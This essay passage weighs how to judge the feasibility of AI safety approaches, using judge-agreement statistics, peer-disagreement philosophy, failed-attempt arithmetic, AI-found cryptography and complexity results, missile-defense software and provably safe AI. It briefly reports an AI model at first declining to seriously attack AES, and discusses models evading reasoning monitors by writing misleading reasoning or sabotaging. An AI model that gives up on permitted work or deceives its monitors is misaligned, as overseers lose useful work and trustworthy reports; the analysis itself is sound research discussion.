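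agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If the judges are better than chance, 53% agreement then implies that each is right 62% of the time, and 68% agreement implies 80%. But the judges came from one fellowship program and one research center, and they had probably read many of the same papers. If they make the same mistakes, they could agree 68% of the time and be right far less than 80% of the time.

Low agreement also makes other comparisons hard to interpret. In a separate trial without discussions, Baig and colleagues asked judges to compare human-written proposals with proposals from the AI system. Each kind won about half the time, but the judges also agreed with each other only about half the time, so the apparent tie may be mostly noise.

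### Better yardsticks

We can learn more about accuracy from a test that compares judgments with something other than the opinions of similar judges.

Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) built *SoundnessBench* from 1,099 papers submitted to a large machine learning conference, all with methods that peer reviewers agreed were clearly sound or clearly unsound. An AI model removed the results from each paper, leaving only the idea and the planned experiments. Twelve AI models then had to say whether the plan could properly test the idea.

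The models accepted 92% of the sound plans but also 74% of the unsound ones. When Ho and colleagues told them to reject any plan that wasn't clearly strong, the models accepted 20% of the unsound plans and 36% of the sound ones. GPT-5.4 went from accepting about three quarters of the sound plans to rejecting every plan in the set. The new instructions made the models stricter but not much better at telling sound plans from unsound ones. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* (2026) reports that small changes in the setup can also lead to very different judgments of novelty.

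The wording of a question also affects people's estimates. Kahneman and Klein describe an experiment in which people first say whether the average German car costs more or less than a given figure, then estimate the average price. Starting with $100,000 instead of $30,000 can raise their estimates by about $35,000. A researcher may therefore give a different probability when asked "Is this doomed?" than when asked "Could this work?"

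The conference reviewers had seen the results of the experiments, which might have affected their scores. To check this, Ho and colleagues had 12 machine learning researchers judge 327 of the plans without the results. Their published error rates imply that these researchers agreed with the reviewers on about 80% of the plans. So people can often tell from a plan alone whether it is sound, at least when reviewers consider the case clear. But "sound" only means that the experiment would be a fair test of the idea, and a fair test can show that an approach fails.

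TastyBench instead measured how quickly 38 papers from early 2024 on training language models by reward gained citations. Several AI models then compared short descriptions of the papers, and all were about equally bad at predicting which would gain citations fastest. One model did better when it could read the full introductions and methods sections, but those often hint at the results. Citation growth is also a poor measure of feasibility, because researchers cite papers that are useful, famous or wrong in an interesting way. TastyBench itself describes citation growth as a flawed measure.

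The most direct way to test researchers' intuitions about feasibility is to compare their predictions with results obtained afterwards. Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, showed people and AI systems two ideas for the same task, such as two ways of getting around a model's safety training, and asked which had performed better in experiments. On ideas about language processing, 25 human experts were right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. An AI system trained on thousands of earlier pairs was right 64.4% of the time. This suggests that the descriptions contained useful signs that the experts had not learned to recognize. A researcher sees the outcome of only a few projects a year, far fewer than the AI system had to learn from.

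Si and colleagues (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had 43 researchers carry out ideas from either experts or a language model, spending more than 100 hours on each. The language model's ideas had scored higher before the projects were carried out, but their scores dropped much more than the experts' scores once reviewers saw the finished projects, and the lead disappeared.

Judgment looks much better when feedback arrives during the work. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, October 2026) gave human experts and AI models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Participants chose experiments, a separate AI agent programmed and ran them, and participants used the results to decide what to try next. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing power about 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts, with an uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.4 times. The related model Claude Opus 5 did no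 better than guessing on TASTE. One explanation is that models, like people, become good at judgments that somebody can check quickly. Another is that the TASTE judges' preferences are a poor guide to which research is better.

These tests are all about experiments that take hours or months on existing models. Even doing very well on them would show only that a researcher is good at judging the parts of a feasibility claim that resemble those experiments.

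### When an equally informed person disagrees

Suppose Ana gives an approach a 70% chance of working and Ben gives it 10%. They have read the same papers, have equally good records and have cleared up any misunderstandings. Philosophers call such people *epistemic peers* and have argued at length about how they should respond to their disagreement.

One answer is the *equal weight view*, which Adam Elga named and defended in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). If Ana thought before the dispute that she and Ben were equally likely to be right when they disagreed, she should still think so once they do. She has no reason to prefer one opinion just because it is hers. David Christensen argued for a similar view the same year, using the example of friends splitting a restaurant bill. One works out in her head that each person owes $43, and another, equally good at arithmetic, gets $45. Both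 should become much less sure of their own answer until they check it.

The equal weight view doesn't say how to combine two probabilities. The simplest method is to average them:

(70% + 10%) / 2 = 40%

Another is to average the logarithms of the odds, which is the same as multiplying the odds and taking the square root. Ana's odds are 7:3 and Ben's are 1:9, so the result is

√(7/3 × 1/9) ≈ 0.51

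which is a probability of about 34%. The two methods differ more when somebody is nearly certain. If Ana says 50% and Ben says 0.1%, the simple average is about 25%, but averaging the log-odds gives only 3%. This second method gives a lot of influence to extreme confidence, so it makes sense only if the person has earned that confidence.

Thomas Kelly objected that the equal weight view ignores the evidence the two people started with. Suppose the papers Ana and Ben have read support a probability of about 10%, so Ben judged them correctly and Ana made a mistake. Under the equal weight view, both should move to 40%, which gives Ana's error as much weight as Ben's good reasoning. Kelly argued instead for the *total evidence view*, under which they should consider all their evidence, including both the papers and the fact that a capable person disagrees. Ben should then move a little, perhaps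 to 15% or 20%, and Ana should move much further.

Kelly may well be right about what the evidence supports, but Ana and Ben would find it hard to follow his advice. Ana also believes that she judged the papers correctly, so she will conclude that Ben should change his view more than she changes hers. Elga argued against favoring your own view in this way. If Ana did so every time she and Ben disagreed, then after a hundred disagreements she would conclude that she had been right much more often than he had, even though nobody had checked any of the answers.

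Elga also recognized that people in large disputes often don't count as peers by his definition. In his example, two friends who disagree about abortion also disagree about many connected moral questions, so each already thinks the other is likely to be wrong about abortion. Disputes about AI safety are similar. Yudkowsky and Ngo disagreed about whether alignment is likely to succeed, and also about what evolution shows and how much to rely on elegant theories. Each could reasonably say that the other's mistakes about evolution and theories made him less reliable about alignment. Someone who accepts the equal weight view can therefore give an opponent's opinion little weight without breaking the view's rule. They would need a record of checked predictions to show that this is more than stubbornness.

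### Can rational people agree to disagree?

The economist Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that under certain conditions two people can't go on disagreeing. His theorem assumes that:

- they had the same probabilities for everything before either of them saw any evidence;
- both follow Bayes' rule without mistakes;
- their current credences are common knowledge, so each knows the other's credence, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

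If all of this is true, their credences must be equal, even if they have seen different evidence and never shared it.

The reason is that a perfect reasoner's credence tells you something about the evidence behind it. Suppose Ana and Ben both started at 50%, or odds of 1:1, and then each ran an independent experiment. Ana now says 70%, so her result must have had a likelihood ratio of 7/3. Ben says 10%, so his must have been 1/9. Each can now multiply the two ratios:

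7/3 × 1/9 = 7/27

Ana and Ben both arrive at about 21%. If they had both started at 25% instead, the same announcements of 70% and 10% would bring them to 44%. Neither result is the average of the two announcements, which is 40%. If they had both started at 50% and both announced 70%, they should end up at 84%, higher than either announced, because each would have learned of a second piece of favorable evidence.

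The computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005) that people who meet Aumann's assumptions can get close to agreement in a fairly short conversation. The number of messages they need depends on how closely they want to agree, but not on how much they know. Real disputes about AI safety don't go like this, as the long talks between MIRI's side and Open Philanthropy showed. When people talk honestly for dozens of hours and still disagree, at least one of the assumptions must be false.

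The assumption about starting probabilities is often the one that fails. It also requires people to agree on how probable each observation would be if the claim were true and if it were false. In the earlier example of the patched method, Ana and Ben didn't agree on this, so Aumann's theorem doesn't apply to them. The theorem doesn't show which of them should change, and exchanging credences won't help. They would have to discuss why one of them expects patches from a method that works and the other expects them from a method that keeps breaking.

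### Ten experts who learned from each other

An outsider who can't judge an approach might count the experts on each side. Suppose each expert is right two times out of three, so one favorable opinion has a likelihood ratio of 2. If ten experts independently say that the approach is feasible, the combined ratio is 2^10 = 1,024, and an outsider who started at 50% should be 99.9% sure.

But experts often share teachers, reading lists and employers. Suppose there is some chance that all ten are repeating one opinion they picked up in training, and that this opinion is also right two times out of three. If they aren't repeating it, each judges independently.

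| Chance that all ten repeat one opinion | Combined likelihood ratio | Credence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,024 | 99.9% |
| 1% | 7.1 | 88% |
| 10% | 2.5 | 71% |
| 100% | 2 | 67% |

If there is even a 10% chance that ten experts copied their opinion from a shared source, their agreement is little better evidence than one expert's opinion. Ten independent experts would rarely all agree about a hard question, even if the approach is feasible, so when ten do agree, a shared source is often the more likely explanation.

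Something similar happens when we average the experts' probabilities. If their errors have a correlation of *r*, the average of *n* equally good experts is as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With ten experts and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.8. A thousand such experts would still be worth less than two independent ones. To improve the average, it is better to ask a few people from other fields or research traditions, provided they understand the proposal well enough to judge it.

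The people who know an approach best are also a biased group, because researchers seldom spend years on something they consider hopeless. Suppose 95% of them would call the approach promising if it is feasible, 85% would if it isn't, and the rest would call it hopeless. One researcher calling it promising then has a likelihood ratio of only 0.95/0.85, or about 1.1, while one calling it hopeless has a ratio of 0.05/0.15, or 1/3, which lowers a credence of 50% to 25%.

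For this reason, MIRI's loss of hope in agent foundations is stronger evidence than the same opinion from a longtime critic would be, at least about whether the program could produce results in time. Yudkowsky's advice to give Christiano as much money as he could use also deserves extra weight, because Yudkowsky expected Christiano's scheme to fail.

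## What do failed attempts and earlier disputes show?

Skeptics of an approach often point out that capable people have tried it and failed. MIRI spent years on agent foundations before it lost hope, and none of the 197 entries in ARC's contest solved the diamond-in-the-vault problem. Such failures are stronger evidence when there were more independent attempts, and when each attempt was more likely to succeed if success was possible.

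### What a failure is worth

Let *p* be someone's credence that an approach can work before anybody tries it. Let *q* be the chance that one serious attempt would succeed if the approach can work. After *n* independent failures, the credence is

p(1 − q)^n / [p(1 − q)^n + 1 − p]

Suppose each attempt at an approach that can work has probability q of succeeding. An approach that can't work always fails, so each independent failure multiplies the odds that the approach can work by 1 − q. If q is 0.1, ten independent failures lower the probability that the approach can work from 50% to 26%. If the ten teams tried such similar things that their work counts as only two independent attempts, the probability falls only to 45%.

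People rarely say what they think *q* is, the chance that a single attempt would succeed if the approach can work, although it matters as much as the number of attempts. Ten independent failures lower a 50% credence in the approach to 47% if *q* is 1%, and to 3% if *q* is 30%.

Suppose each entry in ARC's contest had a 5% chance of solving the problem if a solution exists. If all 197 failures were independent, someone who initially gave a 50% chance that a solution exists would now give it about 0.004%. But the entries overlapped heavily. If together they are equivalent to six independent attempts, the same person would still give it 42%.

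The formula also applies when people defend a method by saying that nobody has broken it. Here *p* is the probability that the method has a serious weakness, and each expert's unsuccessful search for one is a failed attempt. Suppose *p* starts at 50%, and twenty experts find nothing, though each had a 10% chance of finding the weakness if it exists. If they worked independently, *p* falls to 11%. If they all checked for the same known attacks, and their searches provide only as much evidence as those of five independent experts, *p* falls to 37%.

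### HAWK

A digital signature lets a computer check who sent a message. HAWK is a signature scheme meant to stay secure even against quantum computers. Its designers included researchers at Leiden University and the Dutch institute Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica, according to the university's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). HAWK was a candidate for a US government standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

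Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, then found a serious attack on HAWK in 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. The one researcher who worked with the model was not an expert in this type of cryptography and gave it mostly organizational advice. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions are still impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers intended, which would remove much of its appeal.

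HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Mathematicians had already proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could use it for an attack. They hadn't established whether anyone could efficiently find one in HAWK's own lattice. Two copies of the model looked into this. One soon rejected the idea as infeasible, and the other worked out how to exploit it. With only the first copy, this would have been one more expert review that found nothing.

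We can also use the discovery to judge the earlier reviews. Suppose the new reviewer finds an existing weakness half the time. In the twenty-expert example, the chance of a discovery is then 5.4% if the experts were independent and 18.6% if they were equivalent to only five independent experts. A discovery is therefore modest evidence for the second description, with a likelihood ratio of about 3.4. SIKE, another candidate in the US government's search for standards, is a second case. It had also survived years of study when two mathematicians broke it in 2022 using a theorem from the 1990s. The attack took about an hour on an ordinary computer.

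Anthropic had more trouble getting Claude to attack AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. At first Claude would not engage with the problem and wrote that there was "nothing easy to find" because no cipher of this kind had been studied more. The researcher told it to keep looking for new ideas, and after several days it found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one. The attack works only on a weakened version with seven rounds of scrambling, and the full ten-round cipher remains unbroken.

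Claude nearly didn't make a serious attempt because of what it had concluded from other people's failures. Researchers also let earlier failures discourage them, and the half-hearted attempts that follow have such a low *q* that they add little evidence.

### What computer scientists had believed

Theoretical computer scientists have relied on failed attempts for decades. They can seldom prove that a problem has no fast algorithm, so they hypothesize that it has none and work out what follows. In October 2026, AI systems settled several of these hypotheses, which makes it possible to compare what experts had believed with the answers.

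Bill Gasarch, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, polled his field three times about P versus NP and related questions (Hemaspaandra and Gasarch, *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*). The share who thought P and NP differ rose from 61% in 2002 to 83% in 2012 and 88% in 2019. Among people Gasarch knew had thought seriously about the problem, it was 99%. Nobody has settled the question. The polls didn't ask about the hypotheses that were disproved in 2026, though one respondent suggested adding two of them next time. For those we have to rely on what experts wrote.

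The 3SUM problem is to decide whether a list of *n* numbers contains three that add up to zero. A simple method takes about n² steps, and the 3SUM hypothesis was that no method could lower the exponent. The all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP) is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network. Its standard method takes about n³ steps, and the APSP hypothesis was that no method could lower that exponent either. The 3SAT problem is to choose true or false for each of *n* variables so that a list of simple conditions holds. The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) was that the time needed to solve it must grow exponentially with *n*.

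Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation method is as hard as solving the hardest problems in NP.

| Claim | Opinion beforehand | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3SUM hypothesis | Widely believed | Refuted |
| APSP hypothesis | Widely believed | Refuted |
| Exponential time hypothesis | Widely believed | Refuted |
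| Unique Games Conjecture | Divided | Proved |
| Randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory | Hardly doubted | Proved |
| A quantum computer can carry out any operation efficiently if it may consult a suitable table of yes-or-no answers | Most experts expected the opposite | Proved |

Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces the reasons Gasarch had written down about two years earlier for believing 3SUM, APSP and ETH. He had two reasons for his view on P versus NP. Many people had failed to find a fast algorithm, and a fast algorithm for one particular problem would also solve every other problem in NP, which he found hard to believe. He wished he had something like the second reason for 3SUM, APSP and ETH, but he had only the failed attempts and his own opinion. He called the failures "not mathematical evidence" but worth noting. After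 the results came out, he scored himself "1-for-4" because he had been right about Unique Games.

Experts were much less sure about the Unique Games Conjecture. Aaronson wrote in *Subhash Khot's prizewinning research* that there was no firm consensus on it. According to a Stack Exchange post that quotes him, the computer scientist Boaz Barak believed it was false until partial results in 2018 persuaded him that it was probably true. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The Mathocalypse* that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, never doubted it, though many of her colleagues did.

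Slow progress also misled people. In the 2019 poll, 35% of respondents thought that randomness makes some problems fundamentally easier to solve quickly. Gasarch suggested this might be because work on removing randomness from algorithms had slowed. He wrote "Maybe it's not true!" about a related claim on computation with little memory. Computational Complexity's *Third Poll on P vs NP and related Questions is out now!* (2019) adds that ten years earlier he would have expected a proof by then. The claim was proved in 2026.

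Wherever the experts in the table were wrong, something they had thought impossible turned out to be possible. We shouldn't conclude from this that experts are usually too pessimistic, because mistaken claims of impossibility are discovered much sooner than correct ones are proved. One algorithm is enough to refute a claim that none exists, while a proof of the claim has to rule out every algorithm. If 3SUM had really needed n² steps, there would probably be no proof of this in 2026, and 3SUM wouldn't be in the table.

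It also matters how far off each hypothesis was. The new exponents are 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. For a million numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves only about 1% of the steps, and the new method has so much hidden overhead that nobody would use it. The hypotheses were false as stated, but someone who relied on them only to predict that programmers would not soon have a much faster method would have been right.

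### Why so many failures pointed the wrong way

Researchers had connected 3SUM, APSP and dozens of other problems by showing that a fast method for one would give a fast method for another. This made the evidence that these problems were hard look stronger, because everyone who failed on a connected problem had in effect also failed on 3SUM or APSP. One problem connected to both is finding which links in a sparse network belong to a triangle. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) write in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* that many came to see it as one of the field's most reliably hard problems and that "the evidence seemed good".

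Claude then found a fast method for a lopsided version of the triangle problem, and the known connections turned it into faster methods for 3SUM, APSP and many others. The earlier failures to find fast methods for these problems had therefore been far from independent. *Hardness for Triangle Problems under Even More Believable Hypotheses*, by Chan, Vassilevska Williams and Xu, includes among its hypotheses versions of 3SUM and APSP for real numbers. These were meant as safeguards, but the new algorithm refuted them too.

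The method modifies a matrix multiplication algorithm from 1982 so that it calculates only the needed entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams say in a footnote that they had tried the same kind of approach with other, better-known identities and failed. An older identity turned out to have the right properties. Someone counting attempts would record theirs as a failure, but a person who knew the details might have noticed that they had tested only a few of the available identities.

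Mathematicians had also proved that APSP needs about n³ steps if the algorithm can use only certain operations. Those proofs are still correct, but they don't apply to the new algorithm because it uses other operations.

Once people know that something is possible, they often find other ways to do it. In the first paper, Alman and Vassilevska Williams could not improve on the known methods for finding four or more numbers that add up to zero, and they explained what they thought the obstacle was. Six weeks later, in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k*, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026) gave a different method for three numbers and extended it to five, seven and every larger odd number. Knowing the hypothesis was false presumably raised both their *p* and the effort they were willing to spend.

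### A new kind of searcher

Suppose there is a 50% chance that everyone who has tried an approach so far lacked something it needs, such as a technique or enough patience, and so could not have succeeded. Otherwise, if the approach can work, each independent attempt had a 10% chance of succeeding. Ten failures then lower the credence that it can work from 50% to 40%, compared with 26% in the simpler calculation. Further failures by the same kind of people can never lower it below 33%, because people who lack what is needed would fail even if the approach can work.

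A searcher with different abilities is therefore more likely to succeed than the long record of failures suggests. A searcher that is no more intelligent than earlier ones may still know several distant parts of the literature, or be willing to spend days on an idea that an expert would drop after an hour.

Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, discusses the puzzle of how many colors are needed to color the plane so that no two points exactly one inch apart have the same color. In 2018, Aubrey de Grey proved that four are not enough by finding a network of 1,581 points that needs five. Others then found smaller networks with the same property. OpenAI later ruled out five colors as well, using an entirely different approach from the search for a larger network that Gasarch had assumed when he heard the news. Years of failed searches for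 a better network had shown little about whether some other argument would work.

*The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) said of several hypotheses, including a stronger form of ETH, that "computer scientists will not likely disprove these assumptions in the near future". That was a reasonable forecast about computer scientists, but ten years later an AI system refuted ETH, which also refuted the stronger form.

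Failures by a new searcher, such as an AI system, are also evidence, but they may be weak evidence too. OpenAI's system settled 372 major open problems, but Fortnow (2026) notes in *Open No More* that it solved fewer than 10% of the problems it received. If the system had a 10% chance of succeeding with an approach that can work, one failure would lower a 50% credence in the approach only to 47%. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, thinks that even ten years of failure by AI would probably not show that a problem is beyond all known techniques, since AI may still miss connections and companies may stop trying.

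Most failed attempts in AI safety also date from before 2026 and were made by a small number of people. MIRI's pessimism about agent foundations was largely about running out of time, and AI that can do mathematics allows more work to be done in a given number of years. That doesn't mean the theory that agent foundations research is looking for exists, or that it would help if it did.

### Could anyone trust missile-defense software?

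In 1983 President Ronald Reagan called for a defense that would make nuclear missiles useless. The resulting program, the Strategic Defense Initiative, would have needed software to detect a launch, tell thousands of warheads from decoys and direct weapons at the warheads, all within about half an hour. In 1985 the program's office asked a panel of computer scientists to study the problem. David Parnas, a leading software engineering researcher who had long advised the US Navy, joined the panel and soon resigned. He explained why in eight short essays, published that year as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*.

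Parnas argued that nobody could ever have good reason to trust the software. The enemy would choose the warheads, decoys and tactics, so the designers couldn't know exactly what the program had to handle. Large programs usually become reliable only after people use them and correct the errors, but the only realistic test of this one would be a nuclear war, which would leave no time for corrections. An engineer who knows that a bridge holds ten tons and twenty tons can be confident that it holds fifteen. Engineers can't infer how software will behave between tested cases in this way, because one wrong symbol can completely change what it does.

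He also objected to replacing testing with mathematical proof. He said that researchers had managed such proofs only for small programs, and that a proof shows only that a program matches its specification, which nobody could write in this case.

The remaining panelists, later known as the Eastport Study Group, reported in December 1985 that the software was feasible with technology that could be developed within several years. They agreed that the defense contractors' plans were bad, because they depended on tight central coordination and left the software until last. The panelists proposed a different design, as a builder does in the builder-breaker method after accepting a counterexample. It had many battle stations that would act largely alone, so an error in one would be less likely to disable the others, and tests of a few stations would show how the whole system would behave.

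Parnas answered that the stations would still have to share information to track warheads and recognize decoys, so they wouldn't be independent. Even with the new design, no one knew what an attack would look like. The two sides also had different standards. The panel thought a defense could be useful even if its software had errors, while Parnas asked whether a government could rely on it enough to give up its own missiles.

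The United States never built the system. The lasers and other weapons were far from ready, the costs were huge, and the Cold War ended. In 1993 the government renamed the program and shifted its focus to defending against smaller attacks. The interceptors it later deployed on land are meant to stop a few missiles from a country such as North Korea, and they have hit their targets in a little over half of their prearranged tests. None of this shows who was right about the software for the original system, because nobody ever tried to write all of it.

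The failure of a smaller system gives some indication of what can go wrong. In February 1991, an American Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 soldiers. The software counted time in tenths of a second but stored the value of one tenth slightly inaccurately. After the system had run continuously for about 100 hours, its clock was off by a third of a second, long enough for the missile to travel more than half a kilometer. The designers had not expected anyone to run the system for so long. The Army had already discovered the error through use of the system, but the corrected software arrived the day after the attack.

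Parnas described this kind of failure, but the Eastport panel had also expected errors, so the failure favors his view only slightly over theirs. It is stronger evidence against the view that careful development before deployment would be enough.

### Can anyone prove that an AI system is safe?

A similar dispute began in 2023, when the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro published *Provably Safe Systems*. They argued that the only way to keep control of very capable AI is to build systems mathematically proven to meet safety requirements. Their plan relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. A powerful AI that nobody trusts could search for the proof, and a small, simple program that people trust could check every step.

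*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) sets out a general version with three parts. A *world model* describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* states what must not happen, and a *verifier* checks that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. For an AI that controls a chemical plant, the specification might set a maximum pressure, and the world model would contain equations for heat and flow. The verifier would check a proof that the pressure stays below the maximum, or at least that the probability of exceeding it is very small.

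Andrew Dickson replied in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols and applies to the physical world only as far as the model and measurements behind it are accurate. Tegmark and Omohundro had hoped for DNA synthesis machines that provably can't make a dangerous organism. Dickson argued that proving this in a strong sense would require a model that predicts what any given sequence does in a human body, and that nobody has anything close to one. He didn't expect AI to supply such models soon, because they also require vast amounts of data about the world. Even a perfect proof about a machine's design wouldn't show that the physical machine still matches it.

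Supporters can reply that a world model may include uncertainty and that many useful tasks are simpler than biology. The equations for a chemical plant, for example, are well understood. A developer could also choose a cautious specification, such as a short list of DNA sequences the machine may produce, so that nobody has to predict the effects of all the others. But each of these options limits what the AI can do, which makes the approach less competitive with AI that comes without guarantees.

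Critics of formal proof have often made a different objection, that proofs take too much work, and they had good evidence. The best-known success was seL4, the core of an operating system, which researchers proved correct in 2009. The proof took roughly 20 person-years for about 8,700 lines of code. In 2022 the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote that AI was still "a long way" from taking one of his papers, filling in the missing details and verifying the proof.

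By late 2026 AI systems were formally verifying proofs of some of the hardest results in the field. Claude checked the main results of the 3SUM paper with Lean, a program that verifies each step of a proof, and OpenAI released a Lean proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. In *Computational Complexity*'s "Another Step Towards Optiland" (2026), Fortnow writes that he "failed to imagine" AI would find the proofs as well. The objection that formal proofs take too much work is now much weaker. But a proof exists only if the claim is true, and a neural network trained without proofs in mind may not have the property its developers want to prove.

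The objection about the real world has hardly changed, and a version of it applies even to mathematics. Gasarch points out that someone may translate a theorem into Lean incorrectly, and Lean may then correctly verify a theorem other than the intended one. Experts can usually catch this by reading the formal statement, which is often short. But a formal statement of "this AI will not seriously harm anyone" would have to describe people and everything that can harm them. Gasarch's mother asked him whether AI could fix her answering machine "and then have Lean verify that it works". Proving something about the machine's program would be fairly easy, but stating what she means by "works" would be much harder.

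The cryptography results show that a claim is much easier to check when people can test it. Anthropic could run the HAWK attack and see whether it recovered a key. Nobody could run the AES attack, because it needs an impossible amount of data, and two researchers took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. People want to avoid running such a test for the worst failures of powerful AI, so a guarantee against them has to rely on the specification.

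We can separate the two objections by giving each a probability. Suppose a critic in 2023 thought there was a 20% chance that the proofs would become practical to produce, and a 10% chance that people could write an adequate world model and specification. The approach then had a 2% chance of working. If proofs become easier to produce and the first probability rises to 90%, the approach's chance rises to 9%, but even certainty about the proofs couldn't raise it above 10%.

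### Which reasons lasted

Parnas was right in 1985 that researchers could prove only small programs correct, but his remark has not held up. Other critics at the time commonly worried that a program of around ten million lines was too large for anyone to manage, yet ordinary cars now run on more code than that. Both claims were about the tools and labor then available, and they resemble the objection that guaranteed safe AI would cost too much.

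His other two reasons still hold. Nobody can specify in advance everything an intelligent opponent might do, or realistically rehearse a nuclear war. Better programming tools don't provide the missing information. Dickson's objection and Taylor's example of a model that must predict cases unlike any it has learned from are of the same kind.

When someone says that an approach can't work, it helps to ask what would have to change for their reason to stop holding. If cheaper labor or a cleverer search would be enough, the next few years of AI progress may remove the obstacle. Obstacles that come from missing information last longer, though people can sometimes get around them by changing the task, as with the list of permitted DNA sequences. Even a correct impossibility proof may cover a narrower task than people assumed, as the proofs about APSP did.

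### Choosing precedents

Two engineering disputes are a small sample, and a different pair might have suggested a different lesson. Optimists about AI safety can cite the Wright brothers and the algorithm for 3SUM, while pessimists can cite missile defense and the long search for a perpetual motion machine. Both lists are accurate, but whoever chose the examples already knew how each case ended.

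Statisticians call the group of past cases used to estimate a probability a *reference class*. The events of October 2026 fit into several. Two of these give figures of 75% and under 10%, but neither figure shows how often experts' long-standing beliefs about what is impossible turn out to be false. The 75% comes from Gasarch's list, on which three of the four assumptions turned out to be false. He wrote about those assumptions together because three of them had just had "a bad month". The other figure is the share of all the problems OpenAI gave its system that received any answer.

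The same case can also support opposite conclusions. The refutation of the 3SUM hypothesis is encouraging for someone seeking an alignment method that others consider impossible, but worrying for someone whose safety argument assumes that an AI can't solve a certain problem, such as breaking a cipher or solving a puzzle that has defeated experts. HAWK is a closer precedent for a monitoring system that red teams have not yet fooled.

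People can guard against this by choosing the reference class before they look at the outcomes, and by including little-known cases. For guaranteed safe AI, someone might list every attempt since 1980 to prove a safety property of a machine that interacts with the physical world, then count how many of the machines later failed in a way the proof was supposed to exclude. They can also try several reasonable classes. If the resulting estimates range from 5% to 60%, the precedents provide very little guidance, and people have to judge the approach on its details.

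## How can a disagreement be turned into questions that can be answered sooner?

When precedents support any estimate between 5% and 60%, people have to argue about the approach itself, which can take years. They can sometimes shorten the argument by finding a smaller question that matters to both sides and that someone can answer soon. Yudkowsky and Christiano each said what would change their mind about capability amplification, but they never agreed on a test that would have changed both their minds.

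### Looking for a double crux

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning skills, teaches a routine for finding such questions. Two people look for a *double crux*, which is a statement they disagree about that would lead either of them to change sides in the original dispute if they turned out to be wrong about it.

In CFAR's example, two people argue about whether schoolchildren should wear uniforms. One thinks uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge each other by their clothes, and the other thinks this is wishful thinking. If each would change their mind about uniforms if they were wrong about this, they can look for evidence of whether uniforms have that effect instead of arguing about the policy.

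The routine has five steps. Suppose Ana thinks developers can keep AI safe with a monitor that reads the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, and Ben thinks they can't.

1. **Find the disagreement.** Ana and Ben don't have to hold opposite opinions. It is enough if one gives the monitor a 90% chance and the other 60%.
2. **Make it concrete.** They replace "keep AI safe" with something observable, such as catching at least 95 of 100 sabotage attempts by the best models of 2030.
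3. **Look for cruxes.** Each makes a list alone, so that neither copies the other, and then they compare. Ana has written that models will still need to write out readable reasoning to do hard tasks. Ben has written that they will soon do most of their reasoning without writing it down.
4. **Check that the crux is real.** Each imagines learning the answer and asks whether their opinion would change. Ben may notice that he would still distrust the monitor, because a model could write misleading reasoning. He then has another crux to add.
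5. **Repeat.** They treat the crux as the new dispute and keep going until they reach something they can look up or test.

In *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook, Sabien says two people have succeeded once they accept the same if-then statements, even if their opinions still differ. Here, those statements are that the monitor will work if models keep writing readable reasoning and won't if they stop. Real opinions can be messier. CFAR mentions people who have eight reasons for a belief, any five of which would be enough, so no single fact will change their minds.

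Sabien admitted that the method "has yet to receive formal study". One reader complained that it encourages people to examine their own beliefs when they should be reading. He said it was like arguing over whether a surgeon is cutting correctly when nobody involved has studied medicine. Ana and Ben could likewise spend an afternoon guessing how often models reason without writing anything down, when other people have already measured it.

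### When does an answer bring people closer?

A question can matter to a dispute and still do nothing to settle it. Suppose Ana and Ben also disagree about a new training method that is supposed to stop models from deceiving their users. Researchers will try it on a small model next year, and Ana and Ben both think the trial has a 40% chance of succeeding. For Ben, a success would raise the chance that the method works on much more capable AI to 60%, and a failure would lower it to 10%. Ana would go to 70% after a success and 60% after a failure, because she expects researchers to repair whatever goes wrong. Their current credences are

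Ben: 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10% = 30%

Ana: 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 60% = 64%

so they are 34 points apart. If the trial succeeds, the gap narrows to 10 points. If it fails, the gap widens to 50. On average they can expect a gap of

0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 50 = 34 points

which is exactly what they have now.

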